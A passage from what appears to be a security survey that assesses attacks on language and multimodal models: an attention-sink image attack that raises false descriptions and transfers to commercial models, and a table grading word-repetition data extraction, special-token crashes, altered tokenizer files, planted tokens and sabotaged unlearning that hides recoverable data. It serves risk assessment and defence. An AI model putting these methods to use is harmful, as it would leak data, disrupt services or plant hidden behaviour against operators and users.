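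The sinks in this attack appear within the model's answer, often on punctuation or short function words, unlike the usual sink on the first token. Wang and colleagues found that sentences after such a sink matched the image less well than those before it. They attribute this to training examples that begin by describing an image and end with loosely related remarks. If so, much of the weakness comes from training data. But the evidence is a correlation, and the sink may mark the point where the model changes topic without causing the errors.

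The attack increases attention to a chosen token but also changes the token's internal representation, so it doesn't show by itself how much the sink contributes. Comparing the full attack with its attention part alone would show this. Su and colleagues report that multimodal models have sinks on both text and image tokens, but having sinks doesn't show that a model is vulnerable to this attack.

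Wang and colleagues also tried images made with one model on other models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two commercial models that are now old. They report that the attack transfers, increasing false sentences by up to 10.9% and false words by up to 12.7%. The attack rates as low risk for ordinary image descriptions, but a company that uses such descriptions in medicine or to control a vehicle should run its own test, because even a small increase in errors could be dangerous there.

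### Evidence of actual misuse

None of these works documents a real attack. According to OpenCVE, the vLLM flaw is not on the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and its estimated chance of exploitation is below 1%. Attacks may still have gone unnoticed, because an operator may mistake a deliberate crash for an ordinary software error and a user may never inspect a tokenizer file. The table therefore shows the strongest public evidence for each attack.

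| Attack | Access needed | Transfer between models | Harm | Shown on | Main weakness | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word repetition | Chat access | Repetition failure seen in several models; 150-fold rate measured only on ChatGPT | Leaked training data | Live service | Attention design and memorized data | High for ChatGPT in 2023; newer models need testing |
| Special-token crash | Sending text to a server | Measured across products, with adapted requests | Outage | Released software and live services | Serving software | High if unpatched |
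| Altered tokenizer file | Getting a victim to load the file | Assumed; shown on Phi-4 | Stolen credentials, changed commands | Laboratory | Unchecked files | Medium |
| Planted token | Getting a victim to transplant it | Measured, with a new token for each base | Unwanted or useless output | Laboratory | Transplant software | Low; medium for those who transplant from untrusted donors |
| Hidden recovery after unlearning | Control of the unlearning process | Repeated on several models, each sabotaged separately | Return of "forgotten" data | Laboratory | Training | Low; medium for those who rely on an untrusted provider |
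| Altered image | Full access to one model, then image upload to another | Measured, with smaller reported effects | False descriptions | Live services | Probably training data, with attention involved | Low for ordinary use |
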